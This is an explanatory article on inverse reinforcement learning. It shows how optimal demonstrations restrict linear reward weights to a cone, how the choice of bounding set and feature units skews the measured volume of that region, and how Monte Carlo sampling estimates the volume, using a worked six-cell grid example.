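# Estimating the volume of the reward polytope consistent with optimal demonstrations

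## What does an optimal demonstration reveal about reward weights?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a learner instead observes a demonstrator who already behaves well and searches for a reward function that would make the demonstrations the best available behaviour.

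An optimal demonstration almost never determines the reward function uniquely. Researchers measure how much the learner still doesn't know by the size of the region of reward functions that fit the behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this region is a cone with flat sides. Restricting the weights to a box makes it a polytope (the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions), and its size is its volume.

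The description of the region goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Ng and Russell treated the size of this set as a problem, which they called degeneracy, and used heuristics to pick the single reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Measuring the volume requires keeping the whole set.

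### The setting, and a grid of six cells

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. *Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári, 2023) defines an optimal policy as one whose expected return is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. The requirement that this hold from every state matters below, because a demonstration usually passes through only a few states.

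*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses an example small enough to work by hand, a grid of two rows and three columns. The top-left cell is terminal, so the episode ends there. The top-middle cell is grey and the other five, including the terminal cell, are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and every move succeeds, but a move off the edge leaves the agent where it was and still uses up a step. The discount factor is 0.9.

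The reward is linear, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w holds one weight per feature. A white cell has features (1, 0) and the grey cell has (0, 1), so the weights w0 and w1 are the rewards for standing on white and on grey. Brown and Niekum point out that a linear reward is not very restrictive, since a feature can be any nonlinear function of the state. However, the difficulty then lies in choosing the features, which all the geometry here takes as known.

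### From a chosen action to an inequality

Suppose the demonstrator is in state s and takes action a. Write Q*(s,a) for the expected return of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal demonstrator wouldn't take a if something else were better, so for every other action b,

Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,b).

This is a statement about returns, and the learner wants one about weights. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, make the conversion using linearity. A return is a discounted sum of terms w·φ(s₀), γ w·φ(s₁), γ² w·φ(s₂) and so on. The weights are the same in every term, so they come out of the sum, leaving

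Q*(s,a) = w·μ(s,a), where μ(s,a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expectation runs over the futures that begin with action a in state s and then follow the demonstrator's policy π. The vector μ(s,a) holds the expected feature counts: how much of each feature the agent will meet, with later encounters counting for less. Substituting into the inequality and moving everything to one side gives

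w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

The bracket depends on the environment and the policy, but not on the reward. If we call it n, the condition n·w ≥ 0 restricts the weights to a half-space bounded by a hyperplane through the origin (a line, if there are two features). Each demonstrated action gives one such constraint for every action the demonstrator did not choose, so three in a grid with four moves. A constraint rules nothing out if a and b lead to the same expected feature counts, because n is then zero and every w satisfies it.

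In simple cases, these inequalities limit how much one reward feature can be worth relative to another. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) describes a robot that walks around a patch of mud to deliver a package. The demonstration takes ten actions, two of which are due to the detour. If each action carries a penalty of 1, the delivery reward must be at least 10 to justify the trip, and the penalty for entering the mud must be at least 2 to justify the detour. The true values in the example are 26 and 3, but the demonstration is equally compatible with 2,600 and 300, because a choice shows which side of a threshold the weights are on but not how far past it they are.

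### Computing the expected feature counts

The counts come from a recursion of the kind known as a Bellman equation, which splits a long-run sum into its first term and the rest. For an agent that follows π from state s,

μ(s) = φ(s) + γ E[μ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state under π. For an agent that takes action a first, the only change is in where s′ comes from:

μ(s,a) = φ(s) + γ E[μ(s′) given a].

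This is the policy value equation with a feature vector in place of the reward, and Brown and Niekum note that solving it takes a single policy evaluation. There is no need to solve a new planning problem for each candidate w.

In the six-cell grid, the demonstrator's policy avoids the grey cell by going down from the top right, left along the bottom row, then up into the terminal cell. An agent that starts on the grey cell steps left into the terminal cell. The recursion works backwards from the terminal cell, which contributes a white count of 1. The bottom-left cell contributes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the remaining cells are calculated in the same way.

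| Cell | Action under π | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (terminal) | none | 1 | 0 |
| Top middle (grey) | left | 0.9 | 1 |
| Top right | down | 4.0951 | 0 |
| Bottom left | up | 1.9 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | left | 2.71 | 0 |
| Bottom right | left | 3.439 | 0 |

Taking differences is now easy, and easier still because the current cell drops out. The agent collects φ(s) whatever it does next, so μ(s,a) − μ(s,b) is just γ times the difference between the counts of the two cells it might move to. In the top-right cell, "down" leads to counts (3.439, 0) and "left" leads to (0.9, 1). The difference is (2.539, −1), and the constraint is 2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0. (The factor γ is positive and can go.)

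For a finite MDP all of this fits on one line. Let T_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under π, T_b the matrix for always taking action b, and Φ the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors. Then (I − γT_π)⁻¹Φ stacks the expected feature counts of all the states, and the constraints are

(T_π − T_b)(I − γT_π)⁻¹Φw ≥ 0 for every action b.

With the vector of state rewards in place of Φw, this is the condition that Ng and Russell proved. Each inequality covers only a single departure from π, in which the agent takes one different action and then returns to π, while another policy may differ from π in every state. The inequalities for all states together still hold exactly when π is optimal because, by Bellman's optimality principle, if no single departure improves on π in any state, no combination of departures does either. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove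 the condition this way, as a chain of equivalences.

### Why the surviving weights form a cone

The feasible region is the set of weights w that satisfy every constraint n·w ≥ 0 from the demonstrations. If u and v are in the region and α and β are non-negative, then αu + βv is also in the region, because n·(αu + βv) = α(n·u) + β(n·v) is a sum of non-negative terms for each constraint. The region is therefore a convex cone. It has no holes or dents, and it contains the entire ray from the origin through any of its nonzero points.

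Two kinds of ambiguity remain whatever the demonstrations are. First, w = 0 always satisfies the inequalities, because n·0 = 0 for every n. Under these weights every policy earns nothing, so every policy is optimal. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to IRL for general readers, counts this among the solutions that are "just silly". Second, if w satisfies the inequalities, so do 2w and 1,000w, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no comparison between policies. At best, then, demonstrations determine the direction of w but not its length. The region is therefore unbounded, and a finite volume can be measured only within a chosen bounded set.

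Unlike positive scaling, adding a constant to all rewards can change which policy is optimal if the process can end. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, count both among the changes that preserve the ranking of policies, because in their setting the process never ends and every policy gains the same amount from the constant. The six-cell grid, however, has a terminal cell. With weights of (−1, −3), the agent does best by taking the long way home. Adding 4 to both weights gives (3, 1), and the agent then does best by never going home.

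### The full policy and a single trajectory

Brown and Niekum call the set of weights under which a policy π is optimal its behavioural equivalence class. In the grid, the agent acts in five cells and rejects three actions in each, which gives fifteen inequalities. Twelve of them reduce to w0 ≤ 0. In these twelve, the rejected action would only have kept the agent on white cells for longer, which would have been better if white cells gave a positive reward.

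The other three all involve the grey cell:

- From the top right, going down beats going left: w1 ≤ 2.539·w0.
- From the bottom middle, going left beats going up: w1 ≤ w0.
- From the grey cell itself, leaving beats bumping into the wall: w1 ≤ 0.1·w0.

Since w0 is negative or zero, the first of these implies the other two. The behavioural equivalence class is the wedge w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, which matches the published result.

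The number 2.539 comes from comparing two routes home from the top right. The direct route takes two steps and passes through the grey cell, while the longer route takes four steps, all on white. Cancelling the terms the routes share and dividing by γ leaves one grey cell against 1 + γ² + γ³ white ones. Without discounting, that sum would be 3. With γ = 0.9, the two extra steps at the end count for a bit less, and the sum is 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539. An agent that takes the longer route must therefore find grey at least 2.539 times as bad as white.

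Now suppose the learner sees only one trajectory, which runs left along the bottom row to the corner and then up. The result is the same whether it starts from the bottom right or the bottom middle. The demonstrator's one informative choice is in the bottom middle, where it could have gone up through the grey cell and reached home in the same number of steps. It didn't, so grey is no better than white. The feasible region is w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ w0, a wider wedge that contains the first one and includes equal weights for grey and white on its edge.

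The difference between the two wedges affects behaviour. The weights w = (−1, −2), which make grey twice as bad as white, satisfy both constraints from the bottom row. But for an agent with these weights starting in the top-right cell, the direct route has a return of −(1 + 1.8 + 0.81) = −3.61, while the way round has a return of −4.0951. The agent therefore walks straight through the grey cell, which the demonstrator would never do. With w = (−1, −3), the direct route has a return of −4.51, so the agent goes round.

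A full policy constrains the weights more than one trajectory does because it includes more choices. Each new state can only add half-spaces to the intersection, so the region shrinks or stays the same. Repeating the same choices adds no constraints, so a thousand trajectories along the bottom row leave the same wedge as one. Lazzati and Metelli show more generally that, with unlimited data, the rewards compatible with an optimal expert are those that make its actions optimal in the states it reaches, with no such requirement in other states. The choice of starting point can make a large difference. One trajectory from the top right passes through the cell where the decision is closest, and Brown and Niekum observe that this single demonstration gives the same region as the entire policy.

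### What the learner must already know

There is a catch in the derivation, and it's easy to miss. The expected feature counts assume that the agent follows π after the first action, including after an action the demonstrator rejected. To write down the constraint at the bottom-middle cell, someone has to know what the demonstrator would have done on the grey cell, which the trajectory never visits. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, object to exactly this. A learner that builds such constraints needs the teacher's whole policy, or at least a way to sample from it, and they consider that often unrealistic. (Their own formulation solves for the values of states instead and so avoids the requirement.)

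The objection has less force when the teacher does the computing. Cakmak and Lopes and Brown and Niekum both study how a teacher should select demonstrations, and their teacher knows the true weights and can work out π from them. Even then, partial data has a second consequence, which is that the inequalities can admit weights for which the demonstrated action isn't optimal. The shortest useful demonstration in the grid is a single step up from the bottom-left cell. Its three inequalities all reduce to w0 ≤ 0 and leave w1 free, so they admit w = (−0.1, 1), which makes grey cells rewarding. Under these weights, stepping up and finishing earns −0.19, while going right, then up onto the grey cell, then bumping into the top wall forever earns 7.91. The inequalities miss this better alternative because they compare "up" only with going right and then following π, which goes straight to the goal.

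Lazzati and Metelli's definition instead requires the demonstrated action to be best when the agent goes on to act optimally for the candidate reward, which excludes (−0.1, 1). This condition is no longer a fixed list of linear inequalities, because the best continuation changes with w. For a trajectory that runs all the way to the terminal cell, the half-space version keeps every weight vector that explains the trajectory but may also keep some that don't. The two versions happen to agree along the bottom row of the grid. They also agree for any full policy, since it leaves no unvisited state where a different action could be better under a candidate reward.

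Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, note that optimal demonstrations from a policy that visits all states narrow the feasible region to exactly the behavioural equivalence class, and that more demonstrations of that policy in the same environment can't narrow it further. In the six-cell grid, the learner can never tell whether grey is three times or three hundred times as bad as white. Changing the environment can narrow the region further. Larian and colleagues compare two small grid worlds with the same features and true weights but different layouts, and one world's feasible region lies strictly inside the other's.

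The running example shows how this could work. Adding two white cells to the way round raises the threshold from 2.539 to 1 + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵, about 3.786. If the demonstrator still goes round, the wedge gets narrower. If it now cuts through the grey cell, the learner also gets an upper limit, and grey must be between 2.539 and 3.786 times as bad as white.

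## What does the volume of the remaining region measure?

Because the feasible region is an unbounded cone, both wedges from the six-cell grid have infinite area, although one lies inside the other. To compare them, a researcher chooses a bounded set of weights, the bounding set B, and measures only the part of the feasible region C that falls inside it. The result is usually a volume fraction,

vol(C ∩ B) / vol(B).

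If B surrounds the origin, the fraction is 1 before any demonstration and falls as constraints accumulate. The demonstrations determine C but carry no information about B.

A bound on the rewards matters for more than volume. Lazzati and Metelli construct an example in which a learner must act in a new environment using any reward that fits the old demonstrations. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, every policy in this example has an infinite worst-case loss, so worst-case loss can't be used to choose between policies.

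### Cube, ball and simplex

Cakmak and Lopes's measure of uncertainty, as Brown and Niekum describe it, lets each weight vary independently between −1 and 1, which gives the cube [−1, 1]ᵏ, where k is the number of features. Larian and colleagues use the ball of weight vectors with length at most 1. They define reward ambiguity as the volume of the remaining region, without dividing by the volume of the ball. These volumes are comparable only between problems with the same number of features, because the volume of the unit ball changes with k. It is 3.14 for two features, 5.26 for five and 2.55 for ten.

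For a cone, the share of the ball equals the share of directions, which mathematicians call the solid angle. It has two equivalent definitions. *Discrete intrinsic volumes* (2021) uses the probability that a uniformly random point on the unit sphere lies in the cone. *Convex cones spanned by regular polytopes* (2020) uses the probability that a standard Gaussian vector, whose entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, lies in the cone. The definitions agree because the Gaussian density depends only on a vector's length, which doesn't affect whether the vector is in the cone. With the normalisation in *Grassmann angles and absorption probabilities of Gaussian convex hulls* (2019), the whole space has a solid angle of 1, and a cone with fewer dimensions than the space has a solid angle of 0.

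The cube and the ball are symmetric about the origin, so any hyperplane through the origin cuts them in half. The first constraint therefore removes exactly half of the volume. Each later constraint can remove any fraction of what remains, from none to all of it.

The simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, has no such symmetry. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, restrict rewards to a simplex with one entry for each state and action. They do this to fix the scale of the rewards, because their measure of a demonstrator's suboptimality would otherwise grow with that scale. The simplex also excludes the zero reward, but it still contains a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal in their setting.

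Requiring non-negative rewards loses no generality in their setting, because the process never ends and adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Episodes in the grid do end, so the same requirement would not work there. The feasible weights for both grey and white are zero or negative, so the simplex does not intersect the region. A mirrored simplex, with non-positive weights summing to −1, does. In two dimensions this simplex is a line segment, and the region's measure is the fraction of the segment's length that lies inside the region.

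### Exact values in two and three dimensions

With two features, the cone is a wedge with angle θ at the origin, and it covers θ/(2π) of the disc. If n₁ and n₂ are the normals of its two edges, pointing into the wedge, then θ is π minus the angle between n₁ and n₂.

The full policy in the grid gives the constraints w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0. These define a wedge from the direction (0, −1), where only grey is bad, to (−1, −2.539). Its angle is arctan(1/2.539), or about 21.5°, so it covers 0.060 of the disc. The bottom-row trajectory gives w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0, which define a 45° wedge covering 0.125 of the disc.

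In the square [−1, 1]², the full policy's region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1). Its area is 0.197, or 0.049 of the square's area of 4. The trajectory's region is a triangle with an area of 0.5, or 0.125 of the square. This share is the same as in the disc because the two axes and the two diagonals cut both the square and the disc into eight identical pieces, and the trajectory's region is one of them.

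With three features, the directions in the cone form a patch on the unit sphere. Three constraints usually leave a spherical triangle. Its angles A, B and C are the angles at which pairs of the bounding planes meet inside the cone, and they add up to more than π. The surplus, called the spherical excess, is the triangle's area. The whole sphere has an area of 4π, so the share of the ball is

(A + B + C − π) / 4π.

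Suppose the grid also had red cells, and demonstrations had shown that white is no better than 0, grey no better than white, and red no better than grey. The inward normals are (−1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The first two planes meet at an angle of π/4, the last two at π/3, and the first and last at π/2. These angles sum to π/12 more than π, so the share is 1/48. Counting gives the same result, since one weight vector in eight has three negative entries, and one in six of those has its entries in the required order. The same count applies to the cube, so the share there is also 1/48.

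If there are red cells but no demonstration has constrained their weight, the full policy's region still occupies 0.060 of the ball. In three dimensions, the region is shaped like an orange segment, with the same angle as before. If the learner then learns only that red is not rewarding, the share drops to 0.030, even though it has learned nothing more about grey and white. Even a volume fraction therefore needs to be read alongside the number of features.

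A cone with more than three faces meets the sphere in a polygon. For m faces, the excess is the sum of the m angles minus (m − 2)π. With four or more features, there is generally no comparably simple formula in terms of the angles between faces.

### Where the square and the disc disagree

The two shares of the full policy's region differ because rays from the origin travel different distances before leaving a square. Let r(u) be the distance from the origin to the edge of B in direction u. Integrating outwards along each ray gives

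vol(C ∩ B) = (1/k) ∫ r(u)ᵏ du,

where the integral runs over the unit directions in C. In the ball, r is 1 everywhere, so all directions have equal weight. In the cube, r is 1 towards the centre of a face, where a single feature matters, and √k towards a corner, where all features matter equally. A thin cone around a corner direction therefore has about k^(k/2) times the volume of an equally thin cone around an axis.

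With two features, that factor is only 2. The full policy's wedge lies along the grey axis, where the square is narrow, so 0.060 becomes 0.049. With eight features, the number Brown and Niekum use in one of their experiments, the factor is 4,096. A researcher who measures uncertainty in a cube therefore assumes, probably unintentionally, that the demonstrator is far more likely to care about all the features to a similar degree than about one in particular.

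### Changing the units of a feature

The units of the features also affect the volume, and they are easier to overlook than the choice between cube and ball. Suppose someone redefines the grey feature so that a grey cell has features (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). The reward for standing on grey is now 10·w1, so a reward of −3 corresponds to a weight of −0.3. Every reward that was possible before is still possible, every policy has the same return under each of those rewards, and the demonstrations are the same.

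The inequalities become w1 ≤ 0.254·w0 for the full policy and w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 for the trajectory. The wedges widen to 75.8° and 84.3°, and their shares of the disc rise to 0.210 and 0.234.

| Bounding set | Grey feature | Full policy | Bottom-row trajectory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0.060 | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| Disc | 10 | 0.210 | 0.234 | 0.90 |
| Square | 1 | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.39 |
| Square | 10 | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.92 |
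| Mirrored simplex | 1 | 0.283 | 0.500 | 0.57 |
| Mirrored simplex | 10 | 0.798 | 0.909 | 0.88 |

(The simplex shares are larger because both weights are already negative everywhere on it.)

Seeing the full policy leaves less than half as much disc area as seeing the trajectory in the original units, but 90% as much in the new units. Making the grey feature even larger moves this ratio towards 1, and making it very small moves it towards 0.39, so choosing different units can give almost any ratio in between.

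The shares change because the bounding set keeps its shape when rescaling the features changes the weights. In the original weights, the new disc is an ellipse ten times as tall as it is wide. If the researcher stretched the bounding set along with the features, the shares would stay the same, but the set's shape would then depend on which units the researcher used first.

The volume fraction is the probability that a weight vector drawn uniformly from B satisfies every constraint, so the choice of B is a prior, a distribution over weights before any demonstration is seen. Among weight vectors in which white and grey are both bad, the probability that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white is 24% under the original disc and 84% under the rescaled disc. The second figure is higher because, under that prior, rewards for grey are typically about ten times the size of rewards for white.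 Observing the full policy then adds little information because it was already likely under that prior.

Ordinary features raise the same problem. Measuring a robot's path in metres instead of kilometres multiplies that feature by 1,000. Scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 is a sensible convention that makes results reproducible, but it assumes that the extremes of all features matter about equally.

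### What survives when comparing demonstrations

Some comparisons don't depend on the prior. If one region lies inside another, the inner region's share of any cube or ball can't be larger, whatever the units. The full policy's wedge lies inside the trajectory's wedge, and its share is smaller in every row of the table.

When neither region contains the other, rescaling a feature can reverse which one is smaller. Suppose the true weights are (−1, −3) and a teacher can give only one of two lessons. The first shows that white is bad and grey is at least 2.539 times as bad. The second uses different layouts and shows that white is bad and grey is between 1 and 3.786 times as bad. In the original units, the first lesson leaves 0.060 of the disc and the second leaves 0.084, so a teacher who minimises volume picks the first. With the grey feature multiplied by 10, the shares are 0.210 and 0.042,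 so the same teacher picks the second. The lessons rule out different mistakes, and the volume weights those mistakes by their probability under the prior, without accounting for how serious they would be.

Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. In Cakmak and Lopes's procedure, the teacher adds demonstrations until the share of the cube falls below a number chosen in advance. Suppose that number is 0.1. In the original units, one trajectory from the top right of the grid brings the share down to 0.049, so the teacher can stop. In the new units, no demonstration in this grid can bring it below 0.218, so the procedure never reaches its target. Brown and Niekum object that users would have to tune the threshold carefully for every MDP. The rescaled grid shows that users would also have to retune it for every choice of features in the same MDP.

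### A prior that treats policies equally

One response is to drop the features and give each state-action pair its own reward, with a uniform prior over the cube of rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (September 2025) trace this prior to Bayesian IRL, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. They prove that the prior favours some policies over others, even though it gives every reward in the cube equal weight.

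Their counterexample has two states with two actions each. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, both actions keep the agent there, but their rewards may differ. One policy stays in state 1 and chooses the first action in state 2. As the discount factor approaches 1, this policy is optimal when the reward for staying in state 1 is at least the reward for the first action in state 2, which is at least the reward for the second. The reward for moving does not affect this condition, because the agent could collect it only once.

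The cube of four rewards has a volume of 16. There are four deterministic policies (policies that always choose the same action in a given state), so an equal split would give each a volume of 4. The policy above gets 8/3, or one sixth of the cube, which is the chance that three independent uniform numbers fall in one particular order. The other policy that stays in state 1 also gets one sixth. The two that move get one third each, because moving lets the agent choose between two long-run rewards, and the better of two random rewards usually beats a single one.

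The effect can be more extreme when rewards depend only on the state, as in the six-cell grid. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states, where the agent can either stay in its current state or switch to the other. Always switching is optimal only if both states have the same reward, so the set of rewards consistent with that policy has zero volume.

Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias, because the prior encodes knowledge about the demonstrator's policy that nobody has. But the cube can be defended on the grounds that an action that leads to more options is optimal for more rewards, so a learner who is ignorant about rewards arguably should expect to see it more often. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the cube gives all deterministic policies equal weight on average if the environment's transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, so the inequality comes from the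 layout of the particular environment.

Their alternative is to bound the consequences of a reward. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under an optimal policy, and the advantage A(s,a) is how much the return changes if the agent takes action a first, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for a worse one. Any reward that makes a policy π optimal has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′) given a] + A(s,a).

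Each state has one value and one non-positive advantage for each rejected action. With S states and N actions, that makes SN free numbers, as many as there are rewards. Lazzati and Metelli let the values range between −C₁k_π and C₁k_π and the advantages between −C₂ and 0. The resulting box has volume (2C₁k_π)^S · C₂^(S(N−1)).

Converting values and advantages into rewards is a linear map, which multiplies every volume by |det(I − γT_π)|, where T_π is the transition matrix under π. This factor differs between policies. Lazzati and Metelli define k_π as the determinant's absolute value raised to the power −1/S, so that k_π^S cancels it exactly. Every deterministic policy is left with the same volume,

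2^S · C₁^S · C₂^(S(N−1)).

The equality holds partly by construction, because the permitted range of values varies between policies by exactly the factor needed to make it hold. With large enough constants, the new set also contains the original cube.

The N^S deterministic policies have equal shares of the volume. A demonstration that passes through m different states fixes the action in each of them and leaves N^(S−m) policies possible. The remaining share is therefore N^(−m) under Lazzati and Metelli's definition of compatibility, which requires a demonstrated action to be optimal when the agent continues optimally. With four actions, passing through two states leaves 1/16 and passing through four leaves 1/256, whichever states they are. The remaining volume depends only on how many different states the demonstration visits, so a close decision at the edge of a grey cell reduces it by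 the same factor as an obvious step towards the exit. In the six-cell grid, the difference between such decisions made one trajectory more informative than another because features tied the rewards of different cells together, whereas here every state and action has its own reward.

A bounded set built to treat policies equally in one environment can also fail to do so in another. Lazzati and Metelli show this with two worlds that share the same states and actions. In the first, both actions in state 1 keep the agent there. In the second, one of them leads to state 2. They build the bounded set for the first world and use it to measure the policies of the second. With C₁ and C₂ both equal to 1 and the discount factor approaching 1, their formulas give about 40% of the volume to staying and 60% to moving. Larian and colleagues use demonstrations from several layouts to narrow the region further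 than one layout can, but no single bounded set of this kind is guaranteed to be neutral in all of those layouts.

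## How does random sampling estimate the volume, and when does it run out of samples?

With two or three features, a short formula gives the share of the bounding set that the feasible region occupies. Most problems have more features, and Brown and Niekum note that computing a volume exactly is then #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. The simplest alternative is to guess at random and keep score. A program draws N points uniformly from the bounding set, tests each one against every constraint, and reports

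p̂ = hits / N,

where a hit is a point that satisfies all the constraints. This is plain Monte Carlo. In the six-cell grid, the point (−0.2, −0.9) is a hit for the full policy, because −0.9 is below 2.539 × (−0.2) = −0.508. The point (−0.5, −0.9) is a miss. The program never has to find the corners or faces of the region, and on average p̂ equals the true volume fraction p however few points it draws.

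### The error depends on the number of hits

Each draw is a coin toss that succeeds with probability p, so the number of hits has mean pN and standard deviation √(p(1−p)N). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative standard error,

√((1−p) / (pN)).

The full policy in the grid leaves 0.049 of the square, so 1,000 draws should produce 49 hits, give or take 7, an error of about 14%. The bottom-row trajectory leaves 0.125 and should produce 125 hits, give or take 10. A thousand draws are enough to show which demonstration leaves less of the square, but too few to distinguish 0.049 from 0.052. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

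For small p, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of hits, so an error of 10% takes about 100 hits. The number of features doesn't appear in this formula, which is why Monte Carlo has a reputation for working well in high dimensions. That reputation is fair for absolute error, since the standard error of p̂ never exceeds 0.5/√N. But an absolute error of 0.001 is too large to distinguish a region that fills a millionth of the cube from one that fills a billionth.

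If the polytope fills a share p of the sampled region, all N draws miss it with probability (1−p)ᴺ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. With zero hits in N draws, we can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3/N. After 1,000 misses, p could be 0.002 or a billionth. A program would do better to report "below 0.003" than "0", because two sets of demonstrations that both produce zero hits may leave polytopes of very different volumes.

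### Why more features need more samples

Suppose there are k features and the demonstrations reveal only whether each weight is positive or negative. That gives k perpendicular constraints, each of which halves the remaining volume, so the share left is 2⁻ᵏ in both the cube and the ball.

| Features | Share left | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 102,300 |
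| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 105 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 107 billion |

At k = 20, a million draws give about one expected hit, and there is a 39% chance of getting none.

The signs of 20 weights are fairly little information, and the share shrinks much faster if demonstrations also rank the weights by size. In the earlier example with three colours of cell, signs and a ranking together left 1/48 of the cube. With eight features, they leave 1/(2⁸ × 8!), or about one in 10.3 million, so ten million draws would again produce about one hit.

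### Sampling directions

Because the feasible region is a cone, whether a weight vector is a hit depends only on its direction. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore fixes the weights to length 1. The learner starts with a uniform belief over the sphere of unit vectors, and the area that remains after applying a demonstration's constraints measures how informative the demonstration was.

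Drawing directions uniformly is easy. The program draws k independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its length. As in the Gaussian definition of the solid angle, no direction is favoured. (The division is optional if the only purpose is to test constraints.)

Normalising points drawn from the cube gives too many directions near the corners. Discarding the cube points that fall outside the ball gives the right distribution, but keeps only one point in 400 with ten features and one in 40 million with 20. Gaussian sampling avoids this waste, but it doesn't make small regions any easier to hit, so 20 perpendicular constraints still leave about one direction in a million.

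### Dense grids, and four kinds of feedback

A program can also test points on a regular grid instead of random ones. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has 10,000 points for two features and 10¹⁶ for eight. At a billion tests per second, the eight-feature grid would take almost four months. Errors arise where a face of the region cuts between neighbouring grid points, and in the worst case they shrink only in proportion to the spacing. Halving this worst-case error with eight features takes 256 times as many points, whereas Monte Carlo halves its error with four times as many.

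None of this matters for two features, and Larian and colleagues use a dense grid over the unit disc to compare four ways of teaching a reward. (The angle of the wedge would have given the exact share, but a fine grid comes close enough.) Besides giving demonstrations, a teacher can pick the better of two trajectories, correct a robot's trajectory by supplying an improved one from the same starting point, or press an emergency stop. The learner treats a stop as a preference for staying put over what the robot was about to do. If the teacher makes no mistakes, all four kinds of feedback reduce to inequalities of the form n·w ≥ 0, so the volumes they leave can be compared directly.

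Larian and colleagues tested four kinds of feedback in one small grid world with white and grey cells. For each budget from 1 to 20 queries, they drew that many random pieces of feedback of one kind and measured the share of the disc that remained, repeating this 100 times. At every budget, demonstrations left the smallest average volume, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge, and further ones changed it little. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first, which kept shrinking but came close to the volume left by demonstrations only at 15 queries or more. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off while the region was still large, because repeated queries kept cutting in similar directions.

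Part of the advantage of demonstrations comes from how they count toward the budget. One demonstration from the top right of the six-cell grid involves four choices with three rejected actions each, so it contributes twelve inequalities (many of them duplicates), while a comparison contributes one. If a demonstration takes a teacher more effort than a comparison, the curves overstate the advantage of demonstrations.

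With unlimited feedback the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region, ahead of corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave a smaller region than each of the other three, provided that at least one comparison adds something the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply. They also say that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but their measured curves stop at 20 queries, before this happens.

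The six-cell grid shows where the extra information comes from. If the true weights are (−1, −3) and the start is in the top right, cutting through the grey cell has a return of −4.51, while bumping into the wall once and then going the long way round has a return of −4.69. An optimal demonstrator would do neither, so demonstrations can't show which is better. A teacher asked to compare them will prefer the path through the grey cell, which implies that grey is at most 3.195 times as bad as white. Together with the constraints from the full policy, this one answer reduces the share of the disc from 0.060 to 0.011.

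### The original use: choosing what to demonstrate

Cakmak and Lopes introduced the sampling estimate as a way for a teacher to choose which states to start demonstrations from. For each possible starting state, the algorithm follows the optimal policy for a fixed number of steps, adds the resulting constraints to those it already has, and estimates how much of the cube would remain. It gives the demonstration that leaves the least, then repeats the search for the next one. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best immediate choice without planning ahead, because checking every combination of demonstrations would take far too long.

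If several actions are equally good, the optimal policy picks among them at random, so one starting state can lead to several trajectories. In that case, the algorithm chooses the starting state with the best average result, samples several trajectories from it, and keeps the best.

Cakmak and Lopes let each weight range between −M and M and advise choosing M to suit the task. The choice of M doesn't affect the volume fraction, because a cone takes up the same share of a large cube as of a small one.

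The algorithm was tested on four navigation tasks, using two maps with three features each. *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) gives the weights. In Tasks 1 and 2, the robot has to cross light and dark terrain to reach a star, which has a reward of 2. Each step on either terrain has a reward of −1 in Task 1, but in Task 2 the reward for dark terrain is −10. In Tasks 3 and 4, the robot can finish at a star or a diamond, and every other step has a reward of −1. The star and diamond both have a reward of 1 in Task 3, and the diamond's reward is 2 in Task 4.

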